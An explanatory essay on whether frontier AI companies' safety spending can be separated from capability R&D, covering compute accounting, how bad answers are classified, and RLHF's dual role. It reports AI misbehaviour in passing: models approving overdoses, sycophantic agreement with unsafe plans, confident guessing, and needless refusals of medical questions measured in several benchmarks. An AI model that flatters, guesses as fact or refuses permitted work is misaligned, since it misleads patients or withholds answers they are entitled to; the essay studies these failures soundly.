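# Can AI safety research spending be separated from general AI research and development budgets?

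## What a safety share divides by what

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of this research themselves. They also do capability research, which aims to make models do more, or do the same things better, faster or more cheaply. People who want to judge or regulate these companies often ask how much of the research budget goes to safety. Some of them think a rough line between the two kinds of research is good enough for policy. Others think safety is part of making a model work at all, and so has no budget of its own.

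The usual answer to the question is a safety share, which is an amount of safety work divided by a stated total in the same unit, expressed as a percentage. Whoever calculates it has to choose what counts as safety work and which total to use. A company might count only the teams whose stated job is safety, or it might add the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, or some of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The total might be research spending alone or everything the company spends. Two people can therefore publish honest figures for the same company and year that differ by more than a factor of two.

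### Compute, and what companies use it for

A company like Anthropic spends most of its money on compute, the use of computer chips to train, test and run models. People measure compute in chip-hours or in money. Developers first train a model in one very large run, mostly on text. They then shape how it behaves, and often what it can do, in post-training. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers for customers or the company's own staff. Researchers also run many smaller experiments around the big training runs, some for safety and some for capability.

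In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a company's compute into capability research, safety research and inference for customers. All three use the same chips, so an hour of compute used for a safety experiment can't also be used to serve customers or train a stronger model. People are interested in a safety share because it is meant to show what a company gave up.

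### Four units

The shares in circulation count money, compute, staff or papers.

Money is the broadest of these measures because it covers chips, salaries and rent. But the price of the same work can change. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Its personnel bill fell in the same quarter from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion because some option awards had fully vested. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the lower figure. A safety team that did the same work in both quarters could have had a different share of spending in each.

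Measuring in chip-hours removes the effect of contract prices, though an hour on an old chip provides less computation than an hour on a new one. Chip-hours also leave out work that needs people more than machines, such as designing a test or reading transcripts of a model's behavior. A compute share will therefore make a safety program look small if it relies mainly on people and big if it consists of a few large runs.

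Counting staff has the opposite fault. It leaves out compute and infrastructure, the larger part of Anthropic's spending, which came to $9.9 billion in that third quarter, nearly six times the personnel bill. Ten safety researchers with a large cluster count the same as ten who have to wait for chips. Someone also has to decide how to classify people who work on both safety and capability.

The main advantage of counting papers is that outsiders can do it without asking the company for anything. But the count leaves out work the company doesn't publish, and it treats a paper that took two people a month the same as one that needed thousands of chips.

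None of these can be converted into another without more data. A company that has a tenth of its researchers working on safety may give them a tenth of its research compute, or far less.

### One company's costs and four denominators

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI companies, estimates that Anthropic's $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025 included $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, which Epoch AI did not have the data to separate.

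The estimate rests on press reports of the company's projections. In December 2025 the technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Adding the two gives the $9.7 billion. The Information also put spending on training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treated as all research compute. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which implies that the direct cost of serving customers was the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Subtracting training and inference from the total leaves the $2.9 billion.

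Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative", and some of them depend on the margin it used. If the true margin was 30 percent, inference would have cost about $3.15 billion, and the amount left for staff and other expenses would shrink to $2.45 billion without any change in staffing. The research compute figure doesn't depend on the margin, but it does depend on reading "training" as all research, including experiments that never led to a model.

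For showing what a denominator does, the figures are good enough. Take an invented $250 million of safety work at Anthropic in 2025:

| Denominator | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | 6.1 percent |
| Research compute and inference | $6.8 billion | 3.7 percent |
| Research compute, staff and other costs | $7.0 billion | 3.6 percent |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | 2.6 percent |

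Every row describes the same work, but a company that wants a favorable figure will use the first row, and a critic will use the last.

The first row also assumes that the whole $250 million is compute. If $100 million of it is salaries, only the other $150 million should be divided by research compute, and the share drops from 6.1 to 3.7 percent. The numerator and denominator have to include the same kinds of cost, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't check whether they do.

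The right denominator depends on the question. Research compute works for measuring how a company divides its experiments between safety and capability, while total expenses work better for measuring how much of the whole enterprise goes to safety. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. Comparing that figure with another company's safety share of total spending would be a mistake because the denominators differ.

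Converting a share of research compute into a share of expenses requires a separate cost breakdown for each company, because companies divide their costs differently. Epoch AI also has figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Research compute was about 45 percent of expenses at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 59 percent at Z.ai in the first half, compared with 42 percent at Anthropic for the full year. If each company had used 6 percent of its research compute for safety, that would have been 2.7 percent of expenses at MiniMax, 3.5 percent at Z.ai and 2.5 percent at Anthropic.

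The base also changes from year to year within one company. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received 5 percent of all compute spending in both years, its share of research compute spending would have risen from about 6.7 to 10 percent, only because serving customers took a larger share of the total.

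Growth in total spending can instead lower a safety share. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If a safety program's cost had stayed flat over that year, its share of the compute bill would have fallen by about three quarters.

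### What company accounts disclose

Published accounts don't provide better numbers, because a conventional income statement, such as Alphabet's or Meta's, gives research and development as one line. Accountants use that line to separate research from sales and administration, and have no reason to divide it by purpose.

Anthropic's accounts became public on October 26, 2026, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic has as strong a reason as any company to report safety spending separately, because it is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors must weigh that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Yet the large operating costs that analysts have drawn from the filing are grouped by what the company bought, with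 one figure for compute and infrastructure and another for personnel. Safety researchers' chips and salaries are included in the same totals as everyone else's.

In a passage Gan quotes from the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. The compute total is hard to divide because the chips are interchangeable, so a chip used to answer customers' questions now can run an experiment later. To find the cost of research, the company has to record what it used the chips for, not just which ones it bought.

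Gan calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, or about $2.4 billion of the $8.945 billion total for that half-year. The rest, at least 62 percent in 2025 and 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went elsewhere.

A second calculation gives nearly the same number. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a margin of 85 percent in its headline. If that is a gross margin on the half-year's revenue of $16.286 billion, serving customers cost about $2.44 billion, or 27 percent of the compute bill. The agreement suggests that the upper bound comes from counting the whole cost of serving customers as compute. Some of that cost may be something else, which would explain why the figure is an upper bound.

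The 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's own everyday use of its models as well as research, so research may be well below 73 percent. It may also be above it, since paying customers may have used less than their 27 percent ceiling. Some coverage comes close to treating the 73 percent as the research share. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the first-half bill went to research and development and that less than a third served customers. The second claim fits the bound, but the first needs an extra assumption about the other uses. Sacra, an investment research firm, similarly cautions in its profile *Anthropic* that revenue divided by compute does not establish a gross margin, because the compute line includes spending beyond customers' requests.

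The filing allows a rough check on the 2025 estimate. Sacra puts revenue for the year at $4.585 billion, close to the projected $4.5 billion. Inference is 40 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's breakdown, just over the 38 percent ceiling. The estimated compute total of $6.8 billion may be a little low. *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026), a TradeIdea blog post and a weak source, gives a second-hand figure of $7.3 billion. On that total, $2.7 billion of inference would be 37 percent. The broad division between research and customers therefore seems about right, but the check can't show how much of the research was for safety.

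The filing seems to give no figure for that part. Gan, who writes about how much compute safety should get, notes that the non-customer share includes some safety work but gives no amount, and the safety share in Gan's economic model comes from a scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and his ten main takeaways don't include a safety budget. One of them is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, which would be an odd complaint if the filing had stated how much it spends.

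Other companies' accounts don't help either. The published accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai were detailed enough for Epoch AI to separate research compute, inference and staff, but its breakdown has no safety category. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, recounts that OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 reached the public through the press rather than a filing. The statement's headline figures are $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. These figures show how much OpenAI depended on one supplier, but they don't separate out safety spending.

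A company could do better with its own records, because its systems can log which team started a job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. Gan cites earlier work showing that a cloud provider can tell whether a job is training or inference, but says it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, partly because legitimate safety research can also advance capability. A training run that teaches a model to stop inventing citations would look the same in the log whether the company booked it under safety or product quality.

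## When a model answers badly: a safety, usability or capability problem

To book its costs under safety or capability, a company first has to decide what kind of problem each piece of work fixes. That can be hard even for a single wrong answer. In one case, a Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen) twice a day, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, approved the plan. It had checked the total against the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg but had not applied the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

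*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions of this kind about paracetamol and ibuprofen. Two annotators used the official drug labels to mark each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge without more information. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted. The models got between 44.8 and 62.2 percent right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6 percent. They approved between 14.0 and 60.5 percent of the 114 prohibited doses. Most of the eight models are small or old, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

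The paracetamol answer looks like a capability problem, because the model failed to apply a simple rule. It also looks like a safety problem, because someone who follows the advice could damage their liver. Other bad answers about doses are usability problems, in which the model could answer well but the user doesn't get a useful result, for instance because the model refuses a harmless question.

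There are at least four reasonable ways to decide whether a bad answer is a safety, usability or capability problem. One can ask what caused it, what harm it could do, who asked and in which product, or which team would fix it and how. This is an informal grouping made here for comparison, not a standard from the research literature.

### Cause

The test by cause is whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and didn't use it. It goes back at least to OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early model for writing code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) informally calls a system misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it (quotation marks in the original). In the paper's example, a programmer's code already contains subtle mistakes, and Codex may continue it with code that looks good but is wrong. This happens because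 Codex was trained to produce code similar to its training examples, and bad code tends to come with more bad code. On this definition, a model that doesn't know the paracetamol limit has a capability problem. If it knows the limit and approves the dose anyway, it is misaligned, which most people would count as a safety problem.

Researchers test whether a model has an ability by rewording the question, adding relevant context or worked examples, letting the model reason before it answers, or training it briefly on a few similar tasks. If a small change produces the right answer, the model probably had the ability already, though any extra training has to be small, or it may have taught the model the answer. If nothing works, the model may lack the ability, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

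In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, checking separately whether each model had stored a fact and whether it could use it. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a direct question. To check whether it could use the fact, they asked about it in four other ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet couldn't directly recall 26 to 34 percent. When the models reasoned before answering, that fell to 11 or 12 percent. More than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors involved facts it had stored.

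So missing knowledge may explain fewer errors than one would guess, at least for facts that appear on Wikipedia. The real share of stored facts could be even higher, because a model can store a fact and still fail both storage checks. But few people would call failing to recall someone's birthplace a safety problem. The category "capable but not doing it" therefore includes a lot of ordinary unreliability as well as the failures that worry safety researchers.

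Kousar and colleagues ran a similar check by giving their models a sheet of drug facts along with each question. All eight became more accurate, but the median gain was only 3.7 percentage points, and the best model still got just 67.0 percent right. Most of the errors therefore had a cause other than not knowing the limits. They could still be capability failures rather than alignment failures, because a small model may be unable to add up several doses over a day or notice that one of them has no time attached.

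### Guessing, flattery and needless refusal

A model that doesn't know a dose limit often makes up a plausible number instead of saying so. Researchers call this hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two stages of training. In the first, a large training run on text, a model learns patterns, but some facts have no pattern. Knowing a thousand birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out the next one. The paper shows that after this stage, a model should make up answers for at least roughly the fraction of such facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20 percent. The paracetamol limit appears too often for this to matter much, but the maximum dose of a rarely used drug might appear only once or twice.

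The second cause is grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of guessing a dose correctly. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so developers who train for high scores train the model to guess. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.3 minus 0.7, or minus 0.4, and the model would score higher by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring along these lines, because adding a few more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

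A confident guess is hard to classify by cause because it contains two failures. The missing dose is a gap in knowledge. Presenting the guess as fact is misalignment if the model could detect that it was guessing, which is often unclear. The models in the dosing study rated their confidence only slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

Flattery, or sycophancy, is a clearer case. A user writes that they feel fine and that two more tablets surely can't hurt, and the model agrees, although it gives the correct limit when someone asks neutrally. The correct answer shows that the model had the ability. But flattery pleases customers, at least for a while, so a company could describe work to reduce it as either safety or product quality.

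A needless refusal keeps the user from getting an answer the model has. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It refused 222 (17.4 percent). With refusals counted as errors, it scored 79.7 percent, the lowest of the four models in the study, but it scored 96.6 percent on the questions it answered. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it missed or refused, so those questions weren't unusually hard.

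The same study includes an inconclusive result. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When the researchers removed the medical role-play from the prompt and retried the refused cases, the model answered 104 and put the correct disease first in 39.4 percent of them. The other models had scored 20.9 to 27.7 percent on the whole set, though the 104 cases weren't a random sample. Fable 5 clearly had some ability to diagnose rare diseases, but the retest doesn't show whether it could have diagnosed the 1,011 cases it still refused.

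The refusals may not have come from the model itself. Most of those that Okonkwo and colleagues examined on another test were empty, but 39 of 305 contained substantial medical reasoning that something had blocked. This suggests that the answers were blocked by a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs for misuse while the main model is in service. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company fixed a usability problem by loosening the safety measure that had caused it, so staff who did that work could reasonably have charged their hours to either safety or usability.

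Researchers have measured needless refusal for several years. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark for it, used 80,000 prompts and 32 models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the rates depend heavily on which prompts a benchmark uses. Its two automated judges agreed closely on needless refusals, where their scores had a correlation of 0.990, but much less on harmful compliance (answers that the model should have withheld), where the correlation was 0.356. Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. Across 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the rate of needless refusals averaged 11.9 percent and had almost no relation to the rate of safety violations.

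### Consequence

The test by consequence depends only on whether the answer could injure someone. It needs a scale of harm, and in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) adapted a 0-to-5 scale from clinical safety work. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. Three language models rated answers from six small models to real patients' questions. In the 300 answers that Doshi could also check for accuracy, the severity of the risky language had almost no correlation (−0.065) with the rate of factual errors.

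That result is weaker than it looks. The judges ignored correctness by design, so an accurate instruction to take two tablets every six hours still counted as risky language. The error rate measured missing essential points more than false statements. Still, a company that tracks only factual accuracy could overlook its most dangerous answers, because an accurate answer can contain a risky instruction. The scale also seems usable for dose statements, where the judges' agreement was about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.31 and 0.19 for two kinds of language that required clinical judgment.

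Scores on general health benchmarks are less helpful because they combine different kinds of failure in one number. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, has 5,000 conversations and, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, clear communication and other qualities, so a dangerous omission and a confusing sentence both lower the total. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8 percent and the older GPT-4o scored 32.0 percent, but nobody can tell from these totals how much of the difference is due to safety.

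People have therefore classified HealthBench differently. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as a test of performance and safety, while OpenAI keeps its chart of the scores in a folder for capability plots, on a website about deployment safety. A later version for clinicians has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) lists this version under reasoning.

### Context

The same answer can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A pharmacist using a hospital tool would probably notice that 2,000 mg is too much for one dose, but a tired parent using a general chatbot might not. Refusals, by contrast, often leave the professional worse off. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care.

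Context also includes what the company has told its customers. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate state courts. The main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety about a harmful product, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints list dangerous medical advice alongside encouraging delusions and assisting with suicide and violence. They also cite flattery as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that it focuses on product safety and has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

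The states are relying on consumer protection law. Because the company presented the product as safe and reliable, it hardly matters under that law whether the model lacked knowledge or failed to use it. The complaints include poor tax advice among the harms. A private suit from July 2026 also depends on what kind of service the chatbot was providing. The plaintiff accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, after ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says its chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals. California sued in November, also over allegedly deceptive safety claims (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

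These are allegations, and the states have an interest in defining safety broadly. But if courts accept the argument, a company that sells a chatbot to the public as safe will have trouble calling bad medical answers merely a quality issue.

### Remedy

The last test is which team fixes the problem and with what method. Engineers who prepare training data can add missing dose limits, or product engineers can let the model look up drug labels. The people who run post-training can reward the model for admitting ignorance. A safeguards team can retune a classifier that blocks too much, and a designer can fix a confusing layout. This test is the easiest to turn into accounts, because a company already knows what each team costs. But a reorganization can change the amount counted as safety work even if everyone keeps doing the same work.

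The fix for a bad answer may lie outside the model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that helps clinicians with diagnosis where resources are scarce. It runs on a small model that would normally answer a request for a newborn's dose of a strong antibiotic, and a wrong dose is the most harmful output the system could produce. Its developers wrote ordinary code that screens the clinician's text before the model sees it. The code refuses five classes of question, including weight-based doses for children and requests for lethal doses. To avoid blocking a normal medical history that mentions a dose, it requires signs of both a request and a hazard. It made no mistakes on 21 test questions. The developers argue that a safety property that must hold "belongs in the software around the model", where people can test it and it survives a change of model.

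Twenty-one questions is a small test, and refusing is easier than answering. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program to answer dosing questions with fixed rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got about a third of those right. Code can keep a model from giving a dangerous dose, but this kind of safety fix leaves a usability problem because the user still has no answer.

### One hundred bad answers

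To see how much the choice of test matters, suppose a company collects 100 bad answers to questions about medicine doses and finds four causes. Some of the answers in each group could injure someone.

| Cause | Bad answers | Could injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 40 | 12 |
| Confident guessing or flattery | 25 | 11 |
| Needless refusal | 20 | 3 |
| Confusing wording | 15 | 4 |
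| Total | 100 | 30 |

Sorting by cause makes 25 of these 100 cases safety problems (the guesses and the flattery), 40 capability problems (the missing knowledge) and 35 usability problems. The Codex definition, read literally, would give 60 safety problems, because a model that refuses or muddles an answer it could have given is also failing to do what the user wants. Sorting by consequence gives 30 safety problems. Sorting by context makes all 100 safety problems if the product is a medicine adviser that the company sells to the public as safe. Sorting by remedy might give 25 if the company's safety team handles only guessing and flattery, and 45 if it also handles refusals.

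If each answer costs the same to fix, the safety share of this repair budget is 25, 30 or 100 percent depending on the test, though the work is identical. The tests also select different answers. Only 11 of the 25 guesses and flattering answers could injure anyone, so a safety team that worked through all 25 would leave 19 of the 30 dangerous answers to other teams, which might treat them as routine quality work and get to them late.

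Fixes differ in cost, and each affects more than one answer. A single round of post-training can reduce guessing, flattery and confusing wording at once, so the company must divide one cost among several purposes.

### Making a model worse on purpose

The developer would like to remove all of these failures, but sometimes a developer wants the model to perform badly. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Once people have copies of the weights, the company can't recall them or add safeguards, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the release.

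Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

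Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points; without them, the upgrade would have raised the score by about 57 points.

If the released model fails to find a flaw for an authorized security auditor, the auditor will see missing knowledge, which is a capability problem when classified by cause. But the knowledge is missing because of a safety measure. Removing it counts as safety work when classified by consequence, though only a modest amount, since the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The people who edited the training data may well belong to the same team that prepares all the other data.

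The cost of the measure is also unclear. Filtering data and training a second version for comparison take staff time and compute, which Moonshot could record. The lost performance may matter more to the company, but it never appears as an expense. A safety share based on spending would count the filtering but not the sales Moonshot might lose because its model is worse at something customers want.

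### Whether safety is just good engineering

Cases like these lead some people to reject the sorting. The best argument for a single category is that a product that fails is unsafe, so making it safe is part of making it work. A medicine adviser that approves overdoses, for example, would not be considered very capable. In the example above, the 30 dangerous answers come from all four causes, and the remedies include better data, scoring, code and wording, which a competent engineering team would work on anyway. The lawsuits also treat bad medical advice as a defect in a consumer product. If this is right, a company can't separate its safety budget from the rest of its development spending, just as a bridge builder can't say how much of the steel is for safety.

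I think the argument is right about who does much of the work, but it assumes that a better product is also safer, which isn't always true. In the dosing study, the sheet of drug facts raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy, the usual measure of improvement, from 62.2 to 65.7 percent, but it also made the model more likely to tell someone to take too much. The share of prohibited doses it approved rose from 22.8 to 28.9 percent. With a checklist, the same model approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9 percent because it kept answering that it needed more information.

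Kimi K3.1 Pro is a larger-scale example of the same problem. On Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent for K3 to 8.3 percent, but the new model is also more than twice as good at breaking into software. Both improvements make it more useful to someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers. A correct answer to a question about lethal doses also satisfies the user but may lead to someone else's death. The Codex paper expected misalignment to become a bigger problem too as models grow more capable.

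A defender of the single category can rightly point out that good engineers also plan for misuse, just as drug makers put child-resistant caps on bottles. But a drug maker can still say what the caps cost and test whether children can open them. Even if engineers do all the safety work, they can measure how often a model approves an overdose separately from its accuracy. Whether safety scores across many benchmarks add information beyond capability scores is an empirical question. Working out what the safety work costs is harder, because adding drug labels to the training data improves the model's accuracy and may also prevent an overdose.

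## Training from human feedback: one budget line with two purposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of mixed-purpose work, which serves both safety and the product. People choose between a model's answers, and developers use those choices to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals developed the method, and it later became a standard way to make a chatbot that customers would pay for. A company that wants to report the share of its budget spent on safety has to decide how much of the cost of RLHF to count as safety spending.

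### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get high scores. This works for a video game with points, but nobody knows how to write a good formula for scrambling an egg. A simple formula will probably leave something out, and the system may then score well without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

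Their solution was to learn the reward function from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the one that better fit a short description of the task. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second neural network that gives each clip a score *r* and predicts the choice between clips A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B))

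If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 percent. Chess ratings convert point differences into chances of winning in a similar way. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10 percent chance that a contractor had answered at random.

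The system then trained to score highly on the reward model, while contractors kept comparing clips of its latest behavior so that it couldn't exploit weaknesses in the model. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Because people judged less than 1 percent of what the system did, the method required little enough human time to be practical for bigger problems.

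OpenAI's alignment team applied training from human feedback to GPT-3, the company's large language model from 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. The team hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team used a set of 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. The team called the result InstructGPT.

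### From alignment research to a product

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it followed harmful instructions.

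The same training had therefore made the model more useful and more truthful, and in some ways easier to misuse. The final training of the largest model also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. The team concluded that, at least for its customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, which could have justified the project on commercial grounds alone.

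Some of the alignment project's compute went toward preserving abilities GPT-3 already had. The training had lowered its scores on several tests of reading and translation, a loss the team called an alignment tax. Mixing in text of the kind GPT-3 was originally trained on during the final step took extra compute but recovered most of the loss.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already warned in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that training on people's preferences across many tasks could amount to raising general capability, "as users prefer smarter models". They wanted safety researchers to measure capability spillovers (capability gains from safety work) as well as safety gains.

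### Whether the research sped up commercial AI

After ChatGPT's success, some people in the AI safety community argued that RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable and hastening dangerous capabilities. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that researchers need a working basic method before they can make progress on harder problems. Several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, also train models on expensive human judgments and use much of the same machinery. By building that machinery, researchers can see where it fails instead of having to guess from theory alone.

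As for whether RLHF had sped up AI progress, Christiano thought it mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Commercial developers would also have adopted human feedback anyway once it became valuable. Avoiding it would have hidden what the models could do, which might have led to a more sudden jump later. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

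One critic, replying under the post, found this hard to believe. The critic argued that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated the effect at around $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3 and was free and easy to use, and that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

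Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. They still disagreed about what a chatbot without RLHF would have been like. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been hostile to users in early 2023. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Another reply in the thread attributed Bing's behavior to poor training instead, since older models without RLHF repeated themselves less.

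Christiano is probably right that companies would have found the method. It can make people prefer a small model to one a hundred times its size, and using it on the larger model adds only 1.6 percent to that model's training compute, so it wouldn't have stayed unused for long. His argument is weaker on timing, because part of the safety case for the early work is that it let researchers start on the next problems sooner, and it may also have let companies sell better products sooner. He also wrote that research on RLHF isn't automatically alignment research and needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

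Newer methods have made the purposes harder to separate. Models now do much of the comparing that people used to do, often by checking answers against written principles. From 2025, developers also relied heavily on automatic rewards, in which a program runs the model's code or checks its answer to a math problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The last stage of R1's training used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a single training run taught the model to reason better and to avoid harmful answers.

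Human feedback can also create safety problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Post-training also made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking. Counting all post-training as safety work might have been defensible for InstructGPT, but the total would now include a lot of training that makes models more capable and sometimes more dangerous.

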